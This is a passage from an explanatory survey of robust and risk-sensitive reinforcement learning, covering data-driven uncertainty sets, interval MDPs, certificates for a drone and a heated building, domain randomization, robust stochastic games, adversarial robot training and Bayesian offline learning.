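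Mu, Pomatto and coauthors proved in 2024 that any monotone measure (one that never falls when every return rises) that is additive in this way is a weighted mixture of entropic risk measures with different values of β. Doubling every return has the same effect as doubling every β in the mixture and then doubling the result. A mixture that must stay the same under such rescaling can therefore contain only the values of β that rescaling doesn't change, namely minus infinity, zero and plus infinity, which give the minimum, average and maximum return.

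Mixtures of the minimum, average and maximum are still possible at this point. Setting Y = 0 rules them out by adding the condition ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for non-negative returns. For example, suppose ρ is half the minimum plus half the maximum, and X and Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then ρ(X), ρ(Z) and ρ(ZX) are all ½, but the condition requires ρ(ZX) to be ¼. Only the pure minimum, average and maximum remain. For static kernels, the average is also ruled out because it fails in the survival process.

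A variant of the theorem replaces monotonicity with a continuity condition, under which a small change in the distribution of returns can't change the measure much. The average is then the only candidate for resampled kernels, and no measure qualifies for static ones. The worst case fails this condition because a disastrous kernel determines its value even if that kernel's probability is one in a billion.

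Benyamine and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of why no new model with a Bellman equation has followed robust MDPs, despite much interest in percentiles and CVaR. An engineer who faces a fixed unknown kernel and wants to use value iteration on the original states has to choose between extreme pessimism and extreme optimism. She understandably picks pessimism, even if she has no opponent.

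The theorem covers only exact Bellman equations that store one number per state and work for every problem in a large class. It does not show that all other objectives are intractable. A particular problem may be easier, and other kinds of methods may still work.

One option is to enlarge the state, for example by adding the running total of rewards for CVaR or the agent's beliefs about an unknown kernel. For value at risk, which is the percentile itself, Hau and colleagues also give a correct decomposition by risk level. In each case the planner must handle many more states, and as the CVaR error showed, one has to prove that the added variable is sufficient.

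Nested risk measures keep the original states by applying the measure again at every step. Osogami showed in the same 2012 paper that for certain measures this is equivalent to a robust MDP, which Chow and colleagues identify as one with a rectangular uncertainty set. Nesting can therefore bring back the step-by-step worst case that the engineer may have wanted to avoid. For the ten strides with a 20% chance of slipping, nested CVaR at α = 0.2 is −10, compared with −3.8 for CVaR of the total. For the ten steps with a 1% chance of falling, nested CVaR is more optimistic, at 0.60 against 0.52. It is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on CVaR of the total. On all five test problems in Petrik's comparison, the policy that optimised nested CVaR scored below the ordinary risk-neutral policy.

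Gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. They estimate how the objective changes with the policy's parameters, then move the parameters in the direction that improves it. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) uses this approach for random returns and proves convergence to locally optimal policies, which no small change can improve, though a much better policy may exist. Benyamine and colleagues point out that the same approach could work for risk measures on an unknown kernel whenever one can estimate the gradient. But they warn that the best policy may need memory, and a search among memoryless policies would then miss it.

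## Guarantees computed from limited data

A robust planner needs an uncertainty set, and the engineer in the earlier examples specified one herself. If she has a log of past transitions, she can compute the set from it instead. She then knows how often a set computed this way will fail to contain the true kernel.

### From counts to an uncertainty set

Suppose the robot takes 100 long strides from an upright position. It falls after 10 of them, stumbles after 20 and stays upright after 70, so the estimated probabilities are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. One way to measure how wrong they might be is the L1 distance between two distributions, which adds up the absolute differences between their probabilities:

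‖p − q‖₁ = Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|.

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and can't exceed 2. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses a standard bound on it, due to Weissman and coauthors. With N independent samples and k possible next states, the estimate p̂ satisfies

P(‖p − p̂‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) exp(−Nε²/2).

The factor 2ᵏ − 2 is the number of possible groups of next states, excluding the empty group and the group of all k. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ underestimates the probability of any group. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that the chance of p̂ underestimating a given group's probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−Nε²/2). Adding this limit over all the groups gives the bound.

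The engineer now picks a chance of error δ that she can accept, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for ε:

radius = √((2/N) ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ)).

Her uncertainty set for this stride contains every distribution within that radius of the estimate. With three next states and δ = 0.001, the logarithm is 8.70, so the radius is 0.417 after 100 strides and 0.0417 after 10,000. To find the worst distribution in the set, nature moves half the radius from the best next state to the worst one. (Only half, because the probability counts once where it leaves and again where it arrives.) The table applies this to the rewards and values from the earlier stride example, assuming that the estimates stay at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70:

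| Strides observed | Radius | Highest allowed chance of a fall | Guaranteed value of a long stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.417 | 0.309 | 7.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0417 | 0.121 | 8.83 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 | 9.02 |

A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller and the engineer surer that the robot falls after one long stride in ten, but the robot falls just as often.

An MDP has many pairs of states and actions, and the guarantee requires all their sets to be correct at once. The usual solution is to divide δ equally among the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, this increases the radius after 100 samples from 0.417 to 0.559. The extra confidence therefore enlarges the sets only modestly, but the engineer now needs 100 samples of every pair, including those that the robot rarely visits. The radius also grows with the number of possible next states. With 100 of them instead of three,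 the radius for a single pair after 100 samples is 1.23, which allows almost any transition probabilities.

A further complication is that the number of samples depends on the data when the agent uses what it has seen to decide where to go. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by treating the outcomes for each pair as if they were an infinite sequence drawn in advance, with each visit revealing the next one. The bound applies to the first n outcomes for every fixed n, so one can make it hold for all the relevant n together, whenever the agent decides to stop. For a pair with no visits, the radius is 2 and the set contains every distribution.

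### Interval MDPs

If the engineer instead puts a separate interval around each transition probability, as in the stride example, the result is an interval MDP. These models are popular in formal verification, where researchers use programs called model checkers to compute the probability that a model meets a precise requirement, such as reaching the gate without falling. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm supported basic interval MDPs in 2024, but general tools for other kinds of robust MDP were scarce.

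To be tractable, the standard methods require each transition to be either impossible or have a lower bound on its probability that is above zero. Suppose a robot can try to get out of a ditch any number of times. If its chance of success per attempt is at least 0.001, it will eventually get out with probability 1, but if the lower bound is 0, its guaranteed probability of ever getting out is also 0. A finite sample can easily produce a lower bound of 0 for a transition that is possible, and Suilen and colleagues point to methods from statistical model checking that handle this problem.

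Statistical model checking verifies a system by sampling it. In its model-based form, a program builds an interval MDP from the samples, computes bounds on the probability of success, and collects more samples if the bounds are too far apart. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) tried to get tighter bounds from the same data. Existing programs typically divided δ equally among all transitions and applied Hoeffding's inequality to each, which wastes a lot of information.

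Suppose the robot takes 1,000 test steps without a fall. Hoeffding's inequality then puts its chance of falling below 3.9% per step, with 95% confidence. A direct calculation lowers this limit to 0.30%, because a robot with chance p of falling at each step would pass the test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.30%. This is a case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, one of the methods that Meggendorfer and colleagues discuss. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 167,000 safe steps to give the same limit.

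They also use the structure of the model to avoid allocating δ unnecessarily. For example, if the engineer knows that an action has only one possible result, she doesn't have to allocate any of δ to it. In their experiments, the improvements together reduced the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

A mistake in the statistics can also invalidate a guarantee. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that one earlier verification paper relied on an inequality called the "Chen bound", but they couldn't trace its derivation or confirm that it was correct.

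### How to read a certificate

A typical certificate has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ". For example, from the 1,000 safe steps we can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a fall is at most 0.30% per step, and therefore that the robot completes a ten-step walk with probability at least 0.9970¹⁰ = 0.97.

The 95% describes the test. If the true chance of a fall were above 0.30%, fewer than one test in twenty would go as well as this one did. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) explains that in frequentist statistics the kernel is fixed and the uncertainty set is a random variable, because it depends on the dataset. The engineer would need a prior over kernels to calculate the probability that this particular certificate is true.

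The 97% is about the walk. Even if the certificate is true, as many as 3 walks in 100 may end in a fall.

The two figures apply differently when she reuses the certificate. Suppose she sends out 1,000 identical robots based on one test. If the certificate is true, she should expect at most about 30 falls. If it is false, it is false for all 1,000 robots. A second test would protect her against an unlucky first one, but it wouldn't prevent any of the falls that the certificate allows.

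More data can raise λ only as far as the policy's true probability of success. If the robot really falls on 0.2% of steps, it completes ten steps with probability 0.980, and a certificate with a higher λ would be false. Each λ also applies only to a particular task. For a walk of 100 steps, the same test supports a λ of only 0.74 at the same 95% confidence.

### A drone of unknown mass

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) computed certificates of this kind for systems with continuous states. In their main example, a drone flies along a line in random wind. They have samples of the wind's effect but not its distribution, and they know only that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg.

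The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions, each of which is one state of an interval MDP. Each action aims for a target region, as calculated for a 1 kg drone in still air. For each wind sample, the method computes a box containing every place where the drone could end up, whatever its mass. The number of boxes entirely inside a region gives the lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and the number that at least touch it gives the upper bound. A statistical margin widens the interval on each side to allow for the limited number of wind samples.

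Each interval is correct with probability at least 1 − 2β, where the engineer chooses β. With L regions and M actions, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − 2βLM. If they are all correct, the controller succeeds with at least the probability computed from the interval MDP, for any mass in the range. The engineer can choose a very small β without widening the intervals much. With 20,000 wind samples, lowering β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ increases the margin on the upper bound only from 0.011 to 0.021.

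Wind samples alone can't shrink the intervals to points. The boxes have width because the drone's mass is unknown and the regions are coarse, so some will always lie across a boundary. The engineer has to weigh the drone or use smaller regions to deal with those boxes.

In the experiment, the drone had to reach position 8 or beyond within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings, Romao and colleagues used 480 regions and compared their controller with one that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. For each starting state, they checked by simulation whether the controller succeeded at least as often as its certificate guaranteed. Their controller passed from every starting state at the extreme masses of 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and it continued to pass at masses well outside that range. The other controller failed from 6% of starting states.

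They had set the random wind to almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass, so the 6% measures the harm from ignoring an unknown parameter and has little to do with random transitions. The simulated drone also obeyed the same linear equations as the planner's model, so a real drone might violate its certificate for reasons this test could not reveal.

Their second example is a building with five rooms, each with a radiator whose power may be 10% above or below its nominal value. The controller has to keep the temperature within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. Ten variables were too many to divide into regions, so they handled each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance of limited size. This makes the result somewhat less precise, because the calculation allows for the worst disturbance at every step. When the rooms were not separated, even a two-room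 version ran out of memory. With the finest division into regions, allowing for the unknown parameters increased the number of transitions from 52 to 82 million and the running time from 5 to 8 minutes.

### What a certificate leaves out

Simulator error is the most serious gap because more simulated data can make it worse. Suppose a robot falls on 5% of steps in simulation and 8% in reality. After 1,000 simulated steps, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.001 gives an interval from 0 to 11.2%, which happens to contain the real rate. The resulting certificate for a ten-step walk, with λ = 0.31, is therefore true of the real robot, which succeeds with probability 0.43. After a million simulated steps, the interval is 4.8% to 5.2% and λ has risen to 0.59. The certificate is now accurate for the simulator but false for the real robot.

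An engineer can widen the set to allow for simulator error. Badings, Romao and colleagues suggest doing this for nonlinear systems by planning with a linear model and treating its errors as a bounded disturbance. They acknowledge that finding the bound is the hard part. Simulated data from the linear model can't provide it.

The world can also change after the engineer collects her data. The L1 bound assumes that all samples come from the same distribution, and Badings, Romao and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across steps and always has the same distribution. If the robot passed its 1,000-step test in summer and frost has since raised its chance of falling to 1% per step, it completes ten steps with probability 0.90, not 0.97.

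Rectangular sets give some protection against this kind of drift because their guarantees hold even if the kernel changes at every step, provided it stays in the set. But the set shrinks as data accumulate. After 100 strides it still covers much of the change that frost could cause, and after 10,000 it covers very little. An engineer who expects drift therefore has to keep the set larger than estimation error alone requires, and she can't work out how much larger from her old data.

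An opponent also need not stay inside a set that the engineer estimated while nobody was interfering. Someone who wants the robot to fall can leave it alone during the test and start pushing afterwards. Suilen and colleagues stress that an uncertainty set isn't necessarily epistemic. Assuming that more data can shrink the set is a separate assumption about the application, and it is usually wrong when the set represents what an opponent can do.

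### Average or worst case when data are scarce

When the kernel is fixed but unknown, an engineer can still choose between averaging over her uncertainty set and guarding against its worst member. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how this choice depends on the amount of data. They considered linear systems with random noise,

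xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where the controller observes the state x and chooses the control u. The cost is the long-run average of a quadratic function of both. The matrices A and B are unknown, and the engineer estimates them from N experiments. She can then design a controller in three ways:

- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as if it were exact.
- Domain randomization minimises the average cost over systems drawn evenly from a confidence set around the estimate.
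- Robust control considers the same confidence set and minimises the largest regret, which here is the cost in excess of the best possible for that system.

One of their examples has a single state variable. The true system is xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, which drifts away from zero without control, and the cost function penalizes control heavily. Suppose the engineer estimates 1.01 instead of 1.05, which is 4% too low. Certainty equivalence gives u = −0.0424x, which is just strong enough to stabilize the estimated system. In the true system, x grows by a factor of 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 per step, so the state grows without bound and the average cost is infinite.

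If the engineer instead designs for the upper end of a confidence set that contains the true value, the controller is strong enough. Designing for 1.10, for example, stabilises the real system at a cost about 29% above the optimum. This excess is reasonable when the alternative is an infinite cost, but she would prefer to reduce it once she has better estimates.

For all three methods, Fujinami and colleagues give upper bounds on the excess cost that fall in proportion to 1/N. For robust control, the best earlier bound fell only as 1/√N, so a hundredfold increase in data reduced it by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. The methods differ in the constant and in how much data they need before the bounds apply:

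| Method | Excess cost with plenty of data | Sufficient data grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Sum of the parameters' contributions, divided by N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | Same, up to a constant factor | ‖P‖¹¹ × b¹⁶ |
| Robust control | Number of parameters × largest contribution, divided by N | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

A parameter's contribution is roughly its uncertainty multiplied by how much an error in it worsens performance. No method can improve on the sum in the first row by more than a constant factor. With 18 parameters, one contributing 1 and the others 0.1 each, the sum is 2.7, while the expression for robust control is 18.

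In the last column, ‖P‖ is large if the system is hard to control even when A and B are known, and b is the larger of 1 and the size of B. The number r measures how far the parameters can vary while a single controller still stabilises all the resulting systems. When ‖P‖ is large, ‖P‖⁴ can be many orders of magnitude smaller than ‖P‖¹⁰, which is the main theoretical argument for robust control when data are scarce. The argument fails if r is very small, since 1/r² can be as large as ‖P‖¹⁰.

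These are upper bounds, so they don't establish that one method is better than another. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control has the worse constant but haven't proved it. Domain randomization also has the worst data requirement of the three in the theory, but their experiments suggest otherwise. On a system with three state variables, over 500 random repetitions, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, it did better than certainty equivalence with little data and about equally well with plenty.

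Averaging over the right confidence set thus seems to provide most of the early protection of worst-case design without the lasting loss of performance. This conclusion applies only to a fixed, unknown system in the family being fitted. Fujinami and colleagues call robustness to simulator error a key explanation for the success of domain randomization in robotics, but leave its theory for future work. Their comparison also doesn't include an opponent, and averaging over a confidence set guarantees nothing against one.

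### An opponent and unknown probabilities in one model

If a robot faces both an opponent and poorly measured probabilities, combining them in one large uncertainty set hides which part of the set more data could shrink. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) models the two separately. Two players choose actions at the same time, and nature then picks the transition probabilities from intervals.

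Take the earlier encounter in the corridor, but with uncertain results. If the robot and the other person choose different sides, the robot gets past with an estimated probability of 0.9. If they choose the same side, the probability is 0.2. Both estimates could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. The best guarantee depends on what the robot knows about the other person and about the probabilities:

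| | Probabilities known exactly | Probabilities within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Other person always keeps right | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Other person wants a collision | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, the robot again tosses a coin. More measurements of the corridor can raise its guarantee from 0.45 to 0.55, but to get any higher, it has to learn something about the other person.

If the two players have opposite aims, the worst transition probabilities for one are the best for the other. He and Parker can therefore treat the opponent as choosing the probabilities too, and solve an ordinary two-player game. For each state, their program first finds the worst probabilities for every pair of actions, using the same greedy procedure as for interval MDPs, and then solves a small matrix game. The guarantee covers an opponent who acts as if she knew the true probabilities, which is pessimistic if she has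 never measured the corridor either.

If the players' aims are only partly opposed, nature becomes a third player that tries to minimise their combined payoff. The program searches for a robust Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone, whichever probabilities the transitions take within their intervals. Such a pair may not exist, even if each kernel has its own equilibrium.

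He and Parker added both methods to PRISM-games and tested them on existing benchmarks. When the players had opposite aims, verification took at most twice as long as for the same game with exact probabilities, in models with up to two million states. When their aims were not opposite, verification was much slower. In one benchmark, two robots try to reach their goals without colliding, and the largest version took 48 minutes, compared with 9 seconds with exact probabilities.

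Small errors also accumulated in that benchmark. In the smallest version, with 226 states, an uncertainty of 0.01 in each probability lowered the sum of the two robots' guaranteed chances of success from 1.55 to 1.50. In the largest, with 20,450 states, the same uncertainty lowered it from 0.49 to 0.40.

The intervals in these tests came from adding and subtracting a fixed amount, so the results have no confidence level. If an engineer computed the intervals from data, the certificate would guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ over the data, that the robot succeeds with probability at least λ against every strategy available to the opponent. More data would narrow the intervals, but the engineer would still need another source for the list of actions the opponent can take.

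## Simulation experiments that train on one kind and test on another

Researchers rarely have certificates for robots with many joints and neural-network policies, so they usually train a policy in a simulator, change something in the simulator, and measure how much of its return the policy keeps.

To test whether a policy trained for one kind of uncertainty can cope with another, an experimenter needs at least four policies: one trained with fresh noise at every step, one with masses and frictions that change from episode to episode, one against a learned opponent, and one with no disturbance. She then tests every policy under every kind of disturbance. The learning algorithm and the amount of training should be the same for every policy, because otherwise they may cause the differences in the results.

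She also has to test each policy on the kind of transition it was trained for. A robot with a heavier body will probably get a lower return however it was trained. If a policy trained against an opponent gets a return of 2,000 with the heavier body, she can learn little from that number until she knows what return a policy trained on heavy bodies gets.

Four studies cover some of these combinations of training and test conditions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots against a learned opponent. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, changed the physical properties of the robot and the floor in each episode. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, compared these two approaches. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, added training with random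 forces to the comparison.

| Trained with | Tested with fresh noise at every step | Tested with changed but fixed physics | Tested against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | – | All four | Pinto and colleagues |
| Fresh noise at every step | – | Lee and Lee | – |
| New physics in each episode | – | Rajeswaran and colleagues; Vinitsky and colleagues; Lee and Lee | – |
| Learned opponent | – | Pinto and colleagues; Vinitsky and colleagues; Lee and Lee | Pinto and colleagues; Vinitsky and colleagues |

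(The middle column includes tests with a constant sideways force, because a force that never changes is as much a part of the kernel as a mass.)

Nearly all the evidence is about whether training against opponents prepares a robot for an unknown body, and none of these studies tests whether training on varied bodies prepares it for an opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) uses a wider set of tests: changed mass and friction, random noise on the actions, and the worst opponent for each policy. Training against a group of opponents worked better in these tests when only the most damaging ones kept learning. Because this result compares two ways of training against opponents, it provides little evidence about transfer from one kind of uncertainty to another.

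### Pushing a robot to prepare it for a heavier body

Pinto and colleagues started from the idea that errors in a model act like extra forces. For example, if the floor has more friction than in the simulator, the effect is like an extra force on the robot's foot against the direction of motion. A robot that can withstand any force up to a certain size should therefore also withstand modelling errors up to a certain size.

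The experiments use five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earns reward for moving forward. The robot and its opponent take turns training, starting with the robot, and each one's policy stays fixed while the other trains. The opponent's reward is the negative of the robot's.

The researchers trained 50 policies per task against an opponent and 50 without one. They then froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it. The policies that had trained with an opponent did better in this test. They also earned more reward under most combinations of changed mass and friction, although they had trained only with the standard values.

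The argument about forces explains only part of this. Hopper's opponent pushes on its foot, while the mass test changes the mass of its torso. No force on the foot exactly reproduces the effect of a heavier torso, so the test includes transition kernels that the opponent could not have reproduced.

In all four of the harder tasks, the policies trained with an opponent also had higher average returns when nothing disturbed them. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the best policy trained with an opponent scored 5,444, and the best trained without one scored 5,093. On Hopper, the best policies were about equal, at 3,590 and 3,614. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from better training in general, because a robot that is pushed repeatedly gets more practice at recovering from awkward positions.

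These experiments compared training against an opponent only with training without any disturbance. The results are good evidence that an opponent is better than no preparation, but an engineer worried about an unknown mass could also vary the mass during training, which the experiments did not test.

### Training on the worst bodies

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Hopper. In each round of training, they drew 240 sets of physical parameters (torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia) and simulated one run with each. They then improved the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the runs. At ε = 1, this is ordinary domain randomization. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, so they began with ε = 1 and lowered it later, which in the comparison below was halfway through training.

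The stated objective is CVaR over the possible bodies, but each body gets only one run, so the worst runs can include ordinary bodies that had a bad start. In practice, the method optimizes against both bad luck and unfavorable transition kernels.

Here are the returns over a grid of test parameters:

| Training | Average | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body with the most likely parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
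| Varied bodies, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied bodies, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied bodies, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the body nearly doubles the average. Concentrating on the worst tenth of runs then lowers that average by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, which seems a good trade for most purposes. Reducing ε to 0.05 brings almost no further improvement, even at the 5th percentile.

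Another experiment tested a mild form of simulator error. Torso mass was fixed during training while the other three parameters varied, and the test then changed the mass. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had also varied in training. This is encouraging, but mass is a parameter that the simulator already has, so the experiment doesn't test effects that the simulator's equations leave out.

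In their last experiment, the true mass and friction were far from the values that were likely under the training distribution. After each run on the true robot, the program updated this distribution by Bayes' rule and retrained the policy. The updating works because the robot has the same body in every run. Five runs were enough for a return above 2,500, which roughly means hopping through the whole episode without a fall, and 11 were enough for a good policy. Learning from scratch on the true robot would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

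### One opponent or several

Vinitsky and colleagues give an example of why training against a single opponent may be poor preparation. A robot learns to walk east while an opponent blows wind from the north or south. If the opponent's policy is deterministic, the robot learns exactly how to lean in each state and may fall over when the wind stops. If the opponent instead adds independent random gusts, they mostly cancel out over the walk. In either case, the robot doesn't learn to prepare for a strong, sustained wind that could come from either side.

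Their remedy is to train several opponents and draw one at random at the start of each run, so the robot faces the same unknown opponent throughout the run. This is close to domain randomization, with a list of opponents instead of a list of frictions. The opponent can add up to 0.25 in either direction to motor commands that range from −1 to 1. A robot with memory could identify its opponent, but these policies received only the current state and their own last action.

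Vinitsky and colleagues swapped opponents between separate training runs to check for overfitting. A robot trained against one opponent did well against that opponent and very badly against opponents from other runs. Robots trained against three opponents mostly did well against opponents from other runs too. This may be because the opponents in a group of three were weaker, since each got only a share of the training data. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that the swaps can't rule this out and point to the results with changed physics as further evidence.

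For those results, they made eight test tasks per robot by putting high friction on some body parts and low friction on others. Averaged over the eight tasks and ten training runs, the returns were:

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One opponent | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three opponents | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five opponents | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
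| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Domain randomization ranks first for Hopper and Ant when tested on mixed friction, even though every body part had the same friction coefficient in training. But for Half-Cheetah it does 35% worse than no preparation.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that the policy trained with domain randomization did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. They suggest that maximising an average led it to sacrifice some frictions for others, but the training must also have failed to find a good policy. On a grid covering the range of masses and frictions it had trained on, it averaged 3,864, while the policy trained with no disturbance averaged 5,659. A policy that maximised the average over that range could hardly lose by so much there. They agree that optimisation difficulties were partly to blame. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9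 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method for Half-Cheetah as well.

So the Half-Cheetah result points to a problem with the training procedure, not with averaging as an objective. It still matters to engineers, because they can only deploy the policy that training finds.

Training against a single opponent helped less than it had in the 2017 study. On the same grid of masses and frictions, it lowered Hopper's average from 1,182 to 1,094 and Half-Cheetah's from 5,659 to 5,593. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because the earlier opponents pushed on carefully selected body parts.

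Both the opponents and the choice of training settings helped prepare robots for changed physics in this study. For every method, the experimenters chose the training settings by average return on the grid of masses and frictions. Even a robot trained only with standard physics therefore benefited from settings chosen for their results under changed physics.

### Noise, random masses and opponents on the same task

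Lee and Lee come closest to filling a whole column of the grid. In their simpler task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They used one learning algorithm with several kinds of disturbance and trained 20 policies for each. The first test applies a constant sideways force of 6 to the pole. The second changes the masses of the pole and cart and reports the worst of 15 combinations. The numbers are costs, so lower is better:

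| Training | Undisturbed | Constant force | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random force at every step | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Random masses in each episode | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Opponent that maximises cost | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Opponent that pays for force | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The policy trained on random masses performs best when the masses are changed and worst under a constant force. The policy trained with random forces does worse in both tests than a policy with no such preparation. It may do poorly under a constant force because independent pushes mostly cancel out.

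The last row is Lee and Lee's own method. Its opponent maximises the robot's total cost divided by the total squared force, so pushing harder helps the opponent only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than the squared force. They designed it this way because an opponent that maximises cost alone tends to push as hard as it can, which can make training unstable. The method wasn't the best in any column on this task.

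These differences warrant some caution because the test force of 6 is more than twice the 2.5 that the opponents could use in training, and results varied between training runs. None of the new method's differences from the best alternative was clearly larger than this variation.

The ranking changed on a harder task with two poles linked end to end, where training with random forces gave the lowest cost of the six older methods in eight of nine mass combinations. It beat training on random masses in those tests, even though the random masses had covered the whole test range. Transfer between the same training and test conditions can therefore be good on one task and poor on another that looks very similar.

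Under a constant force of 4, the new method's policies fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison. Its cost averaged 0.89 over the nine mass combinations, compared with 1.28 for random forces, but that difference is within the variation between training runs.

But even with no disturbance, its cost was about one-thirtieth that of ordinary training, which had evidently not mastered the task in the 100,000 steps each method got. As in the 2017 study, it is hard to separate robustness from having learned the task better.

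Across the nine mass combinations, the new method has a lower average cost than a method that lets an opponent take over the controls on 10% of steps, but someone who cares about the worst combination would probably choose the opponent method. The new method's cost was below 0.7 in eight combinations and 6.17 in the ninth, where the upper pole was heavy and the lower one light. The opponent method's cost was 1.65 in that combination and varied little across all nine.

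Three of the older methods and the new method trained with a learned opponent, but Lee and Lee removed every learned opponent before testing. Their results therefore don't show which policy would do best against an opponent.

### Learning from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a log of past behaviour and can't try actions itself during training. The usual benchmarks test the policy in the same environment that produced the log, with unchanged physics and no opponent. Apart from ordinary randomness, the uncertainty is therefore about a fixed transition kernel that the log covers only partly. Most methods nevertheless plan for something like the worst case, either by penalising actions that the log doesn't cover or by assuming the worst kernel consistent with the log.

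In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tried the Bayesian alternative. They introduce it with the example of a gambler who has 100 plays on two slot machines. In the logged data, machine A pays out half the time and machine B is never played. A sufficiently cautious policy always plays A and wins about 50 times, however good B may be. A Bayesian policy with memory tries B for a while and then keeps playing whichever machine seems better.

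Suppose that the gambler gives B ten plays and stays with it if it pays out more than five times. She wins about 90 times if B pays 90% of the time, and about 46 times if it pays 10% of the time. Her worst case is about four wins below the cautious player's, but she could win about 40 more. The cautious policy is better if B is likely to be bad, or if she can't accept losing those four wins. It is also better if she gets only one play and has no particular reason to expect B to pay well, because she can't use what she learns.

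For robots, Ni and colleagues fitted 100 models to the log and treated them as a sample from the posterior. For each imagined run, the program draws one model and keeps it until the run ends, so the policy can learn to recognise which model it is in. This approximates the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues. The method does not penalise uncertain actions, but it stops an imagined run when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the logged data.

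The imagined runs had to be long, often 64 to 512 steps. The value of an imagined run is the sum of its rewards plus an estimate of everything that comes after it, and that estimate tends to be too high. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues stopped the runs earlier, the estimated values often became far too optimistic and the average score on the main group of 12 datasets dropped from 80.1 to as low as 22.5. (On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.)

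They tested the method on 33 datasets. It set the best known average score on seven, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. On the group of 12 datasets, it averaged 80.1, while the best conservative method averaged 83.6. In the six mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find a goal, it averaged 28.8, while the best conservative method that also learns a model averaged 64.9.

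The results varied with the kind of log. Ni and colleagues count their method as among the best on:

- 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour
- 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage
- 3 of 15 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage

Judging by the slot machines, low-quality logs can favour the Bayesian method because the best actions may be missing from them. Caution helps more with a narrow log, because a cautious policy stays close to behaviour that already works fairly well. Ni and colleagues also suspect that their 100 models approximate the posterior poorly when coverage is narrow. If so, the problem may be the approximation rather than the Bayesian objective.

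The most informative comparison adds only a penalty for uncertainty and keeps everything else the same. On the 12 datasets, small penalties made almost no difference to the average score (79.8 and 80.4), while the largest lowered it to 57.4. But on one narrow Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and in the four mazes where the method scored above zero, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

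They also removed the policy's memory. This reduced the average from 80.1 to 75.8 on the 12 datasets and from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on another group of nine datasets. So memory often helped, as one would expect when the kernel is fixed.

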